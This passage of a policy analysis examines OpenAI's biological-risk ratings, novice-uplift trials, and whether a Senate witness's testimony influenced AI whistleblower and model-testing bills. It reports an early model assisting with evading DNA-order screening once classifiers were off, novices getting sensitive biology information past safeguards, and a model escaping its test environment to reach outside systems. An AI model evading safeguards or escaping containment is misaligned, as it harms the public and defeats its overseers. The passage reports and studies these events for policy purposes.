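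OpenAI faced similar uncertainty in September 2024, when it also had no trial of novices, but it wrote that the o1 models "do not enable non-experts". By July 2025 it was treating the absence of proof as a reason for caution, which is much closer to what Righetti's argument implied. Part of the difference between o1's Medium rating and ChatGPT agent's High rating therefore reflects a change in how OpenAI handled uncertainty rather than a gain in ability.

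### The newest models

OpenAI kept to the precautionary approach with its next models. It treated gpt-5-thinking as High, "similarly to ChatGPT agent", and did the same with all three GPT-5.6 models in 2026.

By then the tests had changed, partly because the old ones had become too easy for the models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports results on TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about errors in unpublished laboratory procedures. Twelve experts with doctorates also took the test, and OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4 per cent, as the threshold for suggesting that a model may have reached High. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4 per cent, or 63.5 per cent after an adjustment for questions it refused. OpenAI thinks this test may soon stop being useful too.

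Four other tests for the Critical level require the model to predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished, such as how a change to a protein affects what it does. GPT-6 Astra missed the threshold on all four. On the protein test, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set the thresholds with the help of expert advice and surveys, and calls them preliminary.

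OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. It determined that both models "meet" the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, which is firmer wording than "treat as High" (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026, quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Mowshowitz doubted that either model deserved a Critical rating in biology, but was not confident.

SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra independently before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61 per cent on a test of practical virology, excluding questions it refused. Experts average around 22 per cent on the same test. SecureBio saw mixed changes since earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability.

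Its most important finding concerned the safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers block dangerous biological exchanges. SecureBio switched off the classifiers and asked an early version for help evading the safety screening that companies apply to DNA orders. The model refused only 2.1 per cent of the requests, where earlier models had refused them all. Versions with all their safeguards on refused every request. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that also refused every request.

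The fault mattered because a jailbreak may defeat the classifiers, and because OpenAI may switch them off for users it trusts. The company offers some biological tools to users on the basis of trust. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model built for the life sciences, lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards.

### What novices could do in a laboratory

High scores on such tests show what a model knows, but not whether a novice can use that knowledge at a laboratory bench. The best direct evidence on that question comes from a trial by the research organisation Active Site, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

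Between June and August 2025, Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with the internet alone or with AI models as well. They attempted five laboratory tasks that together represent reverse genetics, the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, and their main measure was how many people completed the core of the workflow. About four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

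The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62, which would mean it made success much more likely.

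So few people finished the workflow that the trial could have missed an important effect on completion. The participants did separate tasks rather than trying to make a virus from start to finish, as in the trial Righetti had imagined. A determined attacker might have more time than they did, and the models of late 2026 are stronger than those tested. Active Site's comparison group had the internet of 2025, while OpenAI's definition of High compares a model with the tools of 2021.

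Results from tasks done at a computer are very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere, compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of biology problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of the four sets with expert scores they beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

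The two studies used different people and tasks, but the most likely interpretation is that by 2025 AI had made up for much of what novices lacked in knowledge and much less of what they lacked in manual skill. This supports the reason OpenAI gave for keeping o1 below High. If mid-2025 models gave novices only a modest benefit in the laboratory, the older and weaker o1-preview probably gave them no more. OpenAI's statement about non-experts was too firm for the evidence it had in September 2024, but the statement may well have been right.

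### Was o1 a leading indicator?

The phrase proved a good forecast of OpenAI's own ratings. The company suggested in September 2024 that help for experts might be an early sign of further developments, and within a year it was treating its models as High. Troubleshooting scores also rose. In December 2024 o1 did worse than the median expert on open-ended questions about faulty protocols, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra did better than the 80th-percentile expert on a comparable but different test.

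The Medium rating itself is harder to credit with the prediction. AI models were improving at almost everything, and Amodei had told the same subcommittee in 2023 to expect serious biological risk within two to three years. OpenAI also redefined High in April 2025 and applied the new definition three months later as a precaution. The rating would have been a leading indicator in the fuller sense if help for experts had turned into real help for novices, but the laboratory evidence for that is still weak.

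Later events support Saunders's general warning. He told the senators that o1 showed "steps towards" a risk, and OpenAI later concluded that it had to plan for that risk. Later events support his answer to Blumenthal about High models more strongly than his sentence about o1. He had warned that OpenAI would need to secure such models against theft, and that refusal training alone would not make them safe to release. OpenAI's framework now requires stronger security for every High model, and safeguards against misuse before the release of any model that is High in biology or cybersecurity. The company uses classifiers and trusted access to try to address the problem he described.

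SecureBio's test is also a good example of why Saunders wanted outsiders to examine models before release, since SecureBio found a weakness that OpenAI then fixed. The test doesn't show that OpenAI had missed a dangerous ability in o1. The harder tests in December didn't change the Medium rating.

The High rating for a different model in 2025 does not make Saunders's description of o1 more exact, supply the context he left out, or affect whether o1 was "the first system" to show such signs. Anyone who now writes that Saunders told the Senate o1 could help novices make biological weapons attributes to him, and to o1, a concern that OpenAI first acted on ten months later.

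## Whether the testimony shaped whistleblower bills

Saunders's testimony probably had little effect on the main federal whistleblower bill that followed it, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025. As Saunders had asked, the bill would protect employees who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law, and three of its six original sponsors had questioned witnesses at his hearing. But three months before the hearing, he and other AI company employees had already complained publicly that the law lacked this protection. Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's lead sponsor, had taken up their cause by the start of August 2024. When he and his colleagues announced the bill, they did not mention the hearing, Saunders or o1.

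### How to tell whether testimony influenced a bill

The table lists the kinds of evidence that could connect a hearing to a later bill, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| The bill's text, its findings or an official analysis cites the testimony | The drafters had already decided what to do and wanted support for it |
| A sponsor gives the testimony as a reason for the bill | The sponsor already held the view and wanted a vivid example |
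| A sponsor attended the hearing | Senators attend many hearings, often briefly and with other subjects in mind |
| The bill contains what the witness asked for | Other people asked for the same thing, or the drafters copied an older law |
| The bill came after the hearing | Almost anything else that happened in the meantime |

If a witness proposes something new and it then turns up in a bill, the witness is a likely source, but if a dozen people had already proposed it, the match is hardly evidence that any one of them was the source.

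A senator's staff may read a statement and use it without citing it, so a lack of citations can't prove that the testimony had no effect. But without citations, anyone who credits the testimony with shaping a bill needs other evidence and an explanation of why the bill would have been different without the hearing.

### What had happened before the hearing

Until May 2024, OpenAI's contracts barred departing employees from ever criticising the company. Those who did could lose equity they had already earned, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2024) to Sam Altman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote to California's leaders with Saunders about SB 1047, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would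 no longer use or enforce the clauses.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Saunders signed it and later attached it to his Senate statement. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

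- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away equity;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let employees raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protected trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

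In July it emerged that OpenAI whistleblowers had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards Congress had created for people who report securities violations. Whistleblowers gave their letter to the SEC to Grassley's office, which shared a copy with the Associated Press (*OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, ABC News).

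Three letters from Congress to Altman followed in less than three weeks. Senator Brian Schatz and four other senators sent the first on 22 July (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked whether OpenAI would refrain from enforcing its permanent non-disparagement agreements, how employees could raise safety concerns, and how the company protected its models from theft. OpenAI replied on 31 July that it had opened an anonymous hotline in March and that its handbook allowed employees to report to any government agency.

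Grassley (2024) wrote on 1 August that he had been warning about restrictive non-disclosure agreements for more than a decade, and he cited the SEC complaint and the Right to Warn letter. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictions and how many employees had asked permission to disclose information to federal authorities. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that in May the company had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024).

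The 8 August letter from Warren's office came closest to proposing a law. In it, the office asked OpenAI for information that would show whether Congress needed to act to protect people who warn of harm from AI. Members of both parties had therefore taken up the employees' complaint almost six weeks before Saunders testified, and at least one office was already considering legislation.

### What Saunders asked for

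Saunders told the senators that if they wanted to hear from insiders, they had to make it "safe and easy", with a clear point of contact and legal protection for employees who speak up. In his exchange with Blumenthal on whistleblowing, he asked that the contact be in government and that the protection cover serious risks as well as breaches of law.

The Right to Warn letter had already made both points, calling for a route to regulators and identifying the gap in the law. But its signatories had asked companies to act voluntarily, while Saunders asked Congress to legislate. His experience working at OpenAI may also have made his request more persuasive.

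Saunders's sentence about o1's biological risk did little to support this request, because OpenAI had tested for the ability and published the result itself, so no whistleblower was needed. His account of the security weaknesses he had seen at OpenAI was a much better example, because outsiders could not have learned about them from a system card.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

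Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, on 15 May 2025. His original co-sponsors were Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz and Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. House members introduced a companion bill the same day. AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* lists one Republican and six Democratic co-sponsors for the House bill.

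The Senate bill would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, threaten or otherwise punish people for reporting an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. A violation can be a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Whistleblowers need only reasonably believe that what they report meets one of these definitions.

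The protection would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency or Congress, or to a supervisor or anyone else at the company with authority to deal with the problem. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain first to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to a federal court if the Secretary did not make a final decision within 180 days. A successful complainant would get their job back, twice the pay they had lost, and compensation that includes legal costs. No employment contract could remove these rights or force the person into private arbitration first.

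The next table compares the bill with Saunders's testimony and with earlier sources of the same ideas.

| In Saunders's testimony | In the bill | Where it had appeared before |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for reporting serious risks as well as breaches of law | Covers failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" | The Right to Warn letter, and the federal law for government employees |
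| A clear point of contact in government | Lists several places to report, but creates no single contact | The Right to Warn letter asked companies for an anonymous route to regulators |
| OpenAI's most advanced models were open to theft by its own engineers | Covers security lapses that could allow theft of advanced AI | The letter from Schatz and his colleagues |

The bill does match Saunders's testimony on serious risks, but its wording has an older source. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, federal law has for decades protected government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger. Grassley's office described the bill as merging existing AI and whistleblower laws. Grassley has long been interested in whistleblowers and would have known the phrase without hearing from Saunders.

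The bill does not provide the point of contact Saunders wanted. An employee worried about a model would still have to work out which regulator was "appropriate", or choose a member of Congress. If the sponsors had drafted the bill from his testimony, they would probably have included an office or official for AI reports, since that was one of his only two requests on the subject.

The provision on theft is a more interesting match because it is specific and Saunders had described exactly this kind of weakness, but it could easily have come from Schatz, or from wider concern about foreign governments stealing American AI. Eight weeks before the hearing, Schatz and his colleagues had asked OpenAI about the theft of its models, citing a New York Times report on a hack of the company, and he later co-sponsored the bill.

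It is doubtful whether the bill would have protected an employee who reported o1's biological risk. The employee would have had to reasonably believe that the danger was "substantial and specific" and that OpenAI had failed to respond to it properly. OpenAI had called the risk "limited", and its policy required no special safeguards for a Medium rating. An employee who believed that the tests had missed a greater danger would have had a stronger claim.

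### The sponsors and the hearing

The bill has no findings section, where Congress sometimes explains why a law is needed, and its text does not mention the hearing. The sponsors' public statements are therefore the best place to look for a connection.

*Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a release from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, gives only one piece of background, his August 2024 letter to Altman. It quotes four of the bill's supporters in Congress, none of whom mentioned Saunders, o1 or the hearing. Grassley said too many people in AI felt unable to speak up. Coons said he had long worried that technology companies knew much more about their products' risks than regulators did. Schatz spoke of protecting people who report "significant dangers, security failures, or breaches of the law", and Jay Obernolte, a sponsor in the House, called the issue a matter of national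 security.

*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office, does not mention them either. It connects the bill to Coons's earlier work on making online platforms share information with researchers and the public. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* quotes a letter of support from twenty-two organisations, refers to the employees' public statement of June 2024, and again gives Grassley's letter as the background.

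Grassley's failure to mention the testimony is stronger evidence against its influence than it would be from most senators. Saunders had testified to a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee, which Grassley was chairing by the time he introduced the bill, so Grassley could easily have cited the testimony. But the omission does not rule out some influence, because he may have preferred to publicize his own letter rather than a hearing that a Democrat had chaired.

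Grassley did credit whistleblowers in general. In *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*, his office quotes him as saying that AI whistleblowers had come to him to say "that things aren't right". He did not name them. Even if Saunders was among them, that would be evidence of a private conversation, not of the testimony's influence.

At least three of the original sponsors, Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn, attended some of the hearing. None asked Saunders about whistleblowing, and neither release about the bill quotes them, so their reasons for supporting it are less clear than Grassley's. The hearing may have helped persuade one of them to sponsor the bill, but that would be a small effect because Grassley led it.

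Blumenthal, the senator who discussed whistleblower protection with Saunders, is not a sponsor of the bill. BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, lists Elissa Slotkin as the only senator to have joined the original six sponsors. Blumenthal's absence doesn't mean he opposes the bill, but it removes the most obvious way Saunders's answer could have influenced its text.

Saunders probably had more influence as one of the 13 people who signed the Right to Warn letter than through his testimony. Grassley cited that letter before the hearing. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center and endorsed the bill, praised the "brave whistleblowers" who published it, in the Whistleblowers Blog's *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill*. Most likely, the exit agreements and the employees' letter prompted Grassley to act, and the hearing added one more public request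 for something he already wanted.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The new law protects some employees of AI developers who report dangers, but only dangers that reach a "catastrophic" threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. That is a much higher bar than the "serious risks" Saunders had in mind. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies.

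The case for influence is weaker for California's SB 53 than for Grassley's bill. SB 1047, which the legislature passed before Saunders testified, already contained whistleblower protections, so lawmakers needed only to return to their own earlier bill. If the legislature's analyses of SB 53 cite the Senate hearing, that would be evidence that staff found the testimony useful, but the idea would still have come first from SB 1047.

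Saunders may have had some effect on California's SB 53 through his August 2024 letter with Kokotajlo. The letter praised SB 1047's whistleblower protections and went to the people who would later decide on SB 53, so it is a more plausible influence on that bill than a few sentences of testimony to a federal subcommittee.

### The protection that exists in December 2026

Congress does not appear to have passed a whistleblower law for AI. Grassley's bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day he introduced it, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed it there in July 2026. In June, Grassley and Coons had proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which offers a better chance of a vote because Congress treats it as essential. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee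 had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The fate of the whistleblower amendment is unclear. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

For now, an AI employee has to rely on older laws. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers dangers as well as crimes, but only for government employees. Federal protections for private employees generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities violations. Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York is an exception. SB 53 may also protect an employee if the danger is large enough, and employees can use whatever channels their company provides.

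In 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the law might not have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. Twenty House Democrats, citing the New York Times, wrote to Altman that two employees had warned OpenAI's executives months before the incident that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

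The House Democrats were writing mainly about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, which became public in early October 2026. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals is that the three violated its policies for handling sensitive information, and it denies that their concerns about safety played any part. The researchers say they never shared confidential OpenAI information outside the company, and that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

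Outsiders cannot easily settle this. The House members asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) takes the dismissals as evidence that letting companies regulate themselves is dangerous, though Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer.

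Grassley's bill might not have protected the three researchers, because it covers reports to the government and within the company but not conversations with an outside safety group. It would probably not have applied if OpenAI fired them for talking to Greenblatt, as the company's account suggests, but it might have if the real reason was that they had raised serious dangers with their managers. The Right to Warn signatories had gone further in 2024, calling on companies to let employees take concerns to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

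## Whether the testimony shaped bills on testing and oversight

Blumenthal and Hawley published a plan for licensing and testing AI a year before the hearing, and Saunders endorsed parts of it in his statement. Three main federal bills on testing advanced models have followed: one from Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues in December 2024, one from Hawley and Blumenthal in September 2025, and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026. None appears to have become law. The sponsors did not mention Saunders, o1 or the hearing when they announced the two Senate bills. If his testimony affected any of the three, it was most likely the 2025 bill, because its sponsors had led the hearing.

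### The framework of September 2023

In *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, Blumenthal and Hawley outlined the law they wanted but did not yet offer a bill. Kang (2023) reported in the New York Times article *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework* that they drew the proposals from two hearings earlier that year. Altman testified at one. At the other, in July, Amodei warned about AI and biological weapons, so the senators had heard about that danger before they wrote the framework.

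The full text is in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents. It has four parts that matter here:

- **Licensing.** Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, would need a licence. To get one, they would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents.
- **Oversight.** An independent body would issue the licences and could audit the companies that applied.
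- **Liability.** The oversight body and private citizens could take companies to court over harms such as breaches of privacy or civil rights.
- **Transparency.** Developers would disclose essential facts about a model's training data, limits, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. The oversight body would run a public database that included serious incidents.

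These rules would almost certainly have covered o1, a general-purpose model more capable than GPT-4, so OpenAI would have needed a licence for it whatever its biological rating. The framework does not mention biological weapons, and its section on national security deals with keeping advanced AI away from countries such as China and Russia.

Blumenthal presented the framework at a hearing on 12 September 2023. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, he said that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and wanted comments, and that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the hearing that the government should require licences for advanced models and set up an independent agency to oversee them. The framework therefore had support from a senior industry figure a year before Saunders endorsed it.

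The senators had still not produced a bill when Saunders testified. Blumenthal again invited suggestions for strengthening the framework, and told Durbin he hoped the text of a bill would be available "very, very shortly", according to Hendrix.

### What Saunders asked for

Saunders told the senators that regulation must require third-party testing before and after deployment, and that the results "must be shared". He did not say with whom. He praised the framework's independent oversight body and transparency rules as important steps towards these goals. He did not mention licences or liability, which Harris strongly supported.

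Saunders's request for third-party testing went a little further than Blumenthal and Hawley's framework. The senators wanted developers to test their models and an oversight body to audit the developers, but they would not have required an outsider to test each model. After release, they relied on incident reports and independent researchers.

A licence would apply from the start, whereas the approach Saunders described later in the hearing would add requirements only when tests found a dangerous capability.

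If Congress had tied new requirements to OpenAI's own risk levels, the o1 finding would not have triggered them, because OpenAI's rules became stricter only at High. Third-party testing would have mattered more, since an outsider could have checked OpenAI's claim that the models belonged below High, which was the weakest part of its case.

Other witnesses recommended similar measures. Toner called for transparency requirements and a "rigorous third party audit ecosystem", and Mitchell called for documentation and disclosure. A later bill with these features could have been influenced by either of them as much as by Saunders, or by none of the three.

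### The Romney bill of December 2024

Romney introduced S. 5616 on 19 December 2024, three months after the hearing, with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan. Of the three bills, its subject is closest to the o1 finding, because it deals only with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an office in the Department of Commerce to design a test for the largest models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have run the test before release and sent the office the results. The office would have had up to 90 days to review them, and could have banned the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks.

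The office would also have set a baseline for a person's ability to create such a threat without the model. The test would have measured how far the model raised the risk above that baseline. OpenAI's definition of Medium uses a similar comparison, but under the bill the government would have chosen the test and judged the result.

This would have met Saunders's request only partly. Developers would still have run the test themselves, and the sponsors called it a "take-home test". The office would have given Congress statistics on its reviews and their outcomes rather than the results of each test.

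The bill's findings cite testimony from a different hearing, held in September 2023 by a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee, where witnesses said that advanced models could contribute to extreme national security risks. The findings also cite warnings from the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence community and others about biological and other weapons. Neither the findings nor the provisions on testing and review mention Saunders, o1 or a system card.

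The drafters cited a hearing held a year before Saunders's as evidence of the danger, so the absence of his hearing is more significant than it would be in a bill without findings. They may have left it out simply because none of the five sponsors sat on the Judiciary Committee.

*Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, says the sponsors based the bill on a framework they had already released, and quotes Romney as saying they had spent several months turning it into legislation. Romney, Reed, Moran and King had announced the framework in a letter to colleagues, and it already proposed federal oversight to guard against biological threats. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, asks for comments by 17 May, four months before OpenAI released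 o1.

Even in December, the sponsors said the bill was limited to advanced models "still yet to be developed", so they evidently did not see it as a response to a model that people had been using since September.

The bill did not advance after its introduction. FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists the introduction as the only action, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) marks the bill as defunct. That session of Congress ended about two weeks after Romney introduced the bill.

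### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of September 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their own testing bill, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025, just over a year after the hearing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models above the same size threshold as in Romney's bill. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, which could include a model's code, its training data and the model itself. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

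Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) overstates the bill when it says that developers could not release a model until it met the bill's safety criteria. Developers would have to take part in the programme and supply the requested material, but the bill sets no standard that a model must pass. A developer could cooperate fully, get a worrying result and still release the model without breaking this law.

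The programme would gather evidence for later rules. The department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress within 360 days of the bill becoming law, and it would then update that recommendation every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill would give Saunders some of what he wanted. Someone other than the developer would test the model, and the department would arrange independent third-party assessments "to the extent feasible". But much of the testing would be classified. The department would send a report to the developer and its overall findings to Congress, but would not have to publish either. The bill does not specify a second round of tests after release.

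The bill's text does not mention Saunders, the hearing, o1, system cards or biological weapons. The closest passage to the o1 finding refers generally to the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group could use AI as a weapon. If Saunders's sentence about o1 had made a strong impression on the two senators, they would probably have named biological weapons in a bill about testing for dangers.

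The sponsors' statements are no more helpful. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, Hawley says that the risks of AI are growing "unchecked and underreported", and Blumenthal says that companies have rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing. Neither senator mentions a witness or a hearing.

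Blumenthal's complaint resembles Saunders's charge that OpenAI put deployment before rigour. Blumenthal had said much the same in his opening remarks in 2024, before any witness spoke, so the idea may have been his own. But he referred in those remarks to the witnesses' written testimony, so he may already have read Saunders's and taken the idea from it.

Two details of the bill match other parts of the testimony. The bill would require tests at least as tough as the jailbreaks the department expected people to use in the real world, and Saunders had told Blumenthal that users could jailbreak every current system. The bill also lists "scheming behavior" among the dangers, including a model that hides its abilities or aims from the people overseeing it. Saunders had warned of systems that might "hide misbehavior until deployed".

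These matches suggest that the testimony may have had some influence, but both subjects were familiar by September 2025. OpenAI's o1 system card had covered jailbreaks and Apollo Research's tests for scheming. Many researchers had also written about both, so a Senate aide could have learned about them from sources other than the testimony.

The bill had made no progress by June 2026. wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it.

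### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

The main bill on advanced AI before Congress in late 2026 is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July. Its five original co-sponsors include Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors drew it from the broader Great American AI Act. In June, Obernolte and Trahan had proposed a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

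The FRONTIER Act's requirements would depend on the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. Of the three bills, this one best matches Saunders's requests because it combines outside scrutiny with a duty to disclose. It could also make documents like the o1 card, which OpenAI published voluntarily, compulsory for the developers it covers.

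But the bill matches the other witnesses' ideas just as well. Mitchell helped invent model cards, and Toner had asked for transparency rules and outside audits. These proposals were also common by July 2026, and Obernolte and his co-sponsors were House members, while the testimony was given to a Senate subcommittee.

Ripon Advance quotes Obernolte on protecting Americans from catastrophic risk and giving developers clear rules, and Franklin on regulating only a handful of companies. Neither quoted statement mentions Saunders, o1 or the hearing, but a reference could appear elsewhere. Any findings in the bill itself would be a better place to look than these two short statements, and floor speeches on all three bills could also contain one.

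OpenAI now supports the bill's outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had earlier lobbied against SB 1047 and graded o1 itself. Its rival Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim argues that the draft could even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

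House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The full House had therefore not voted on the FRONTIER Act by then, and no later vote is known.

A smaller House bill, more directly relevant to findings like OpenAI's about o1, would require developers of advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). OpenAI called the risk from o1 limited, so whether the bill would have covered a Medium rating depends on how it defines "dangerous".

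### The finding, the testimony and the sponsors' earlier plans

The table compares Saunders's requests with the framework he endorsed and the three later bills.

| | Testing by outsiders | Before and after release | Sharing results | Extra rules when tests find a danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | Developers test, and an oversight body can audit them | Tests before, incident reports after | Public database and data for researchers | No, the licence applies from the start |
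| Romney bill, 2024 | Developers run a government test, and an office can review the results | Test before release | Results to the office, statistics to Congress | Yes, the office can ban release |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Energy Department tests, with third parties where feasible | Developers must join before release | Reports to developers and Congress | No, but the tests inform later rules |
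| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Independent audits | Continuing assessments and incident reports | Model cards | Requirements vary with the developer's size |

The o1 finding, the rest of Saunders's testimony and the sponsors' earlier plans could each have influenced these bills, and the evidence for each is different.

The o1 finding could have reached Congress without Saunders, because OpenAI had published it and the press had reported it. A bill that cited the system card would therefore show that the finding mattered, but not that his testimony did. Neither of the two Senate bills cites the system card or the testimony. Romney's bill covers biological risk, but its sponsors had proposed covering it before o1 existed, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not single out biology.

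The evidence that the testimony as a whole shaped legislation is slightly stronger, though almost all of it comes from the 2025 bill. Hawley and Blumenthal heard or read what Saunders said about jailbreaks, deception and the pressure to release products quickly, and all three subjects appear in their bill or in Blumenthal's statement about it. The bill also focuses much more than the 2023 framework on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Under the bill, the Energy Department would help Congress judge whether AI could become superintelligent or escape human control. Saunders and Toner had both urged the senators to take such systems seriously.

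However, the 2025 bill also dropped the two parts of the framework that Saunders had praised. It has a programme inside a government department instead of an independent oversight body, and it has no public database or general duty of disclosure. If his testimony had guided the drafting, the senators would have been most likely to keep these parts. They may have adopted some of his worries about AI but chosen different remedies, or they may have got those worries from someone else.

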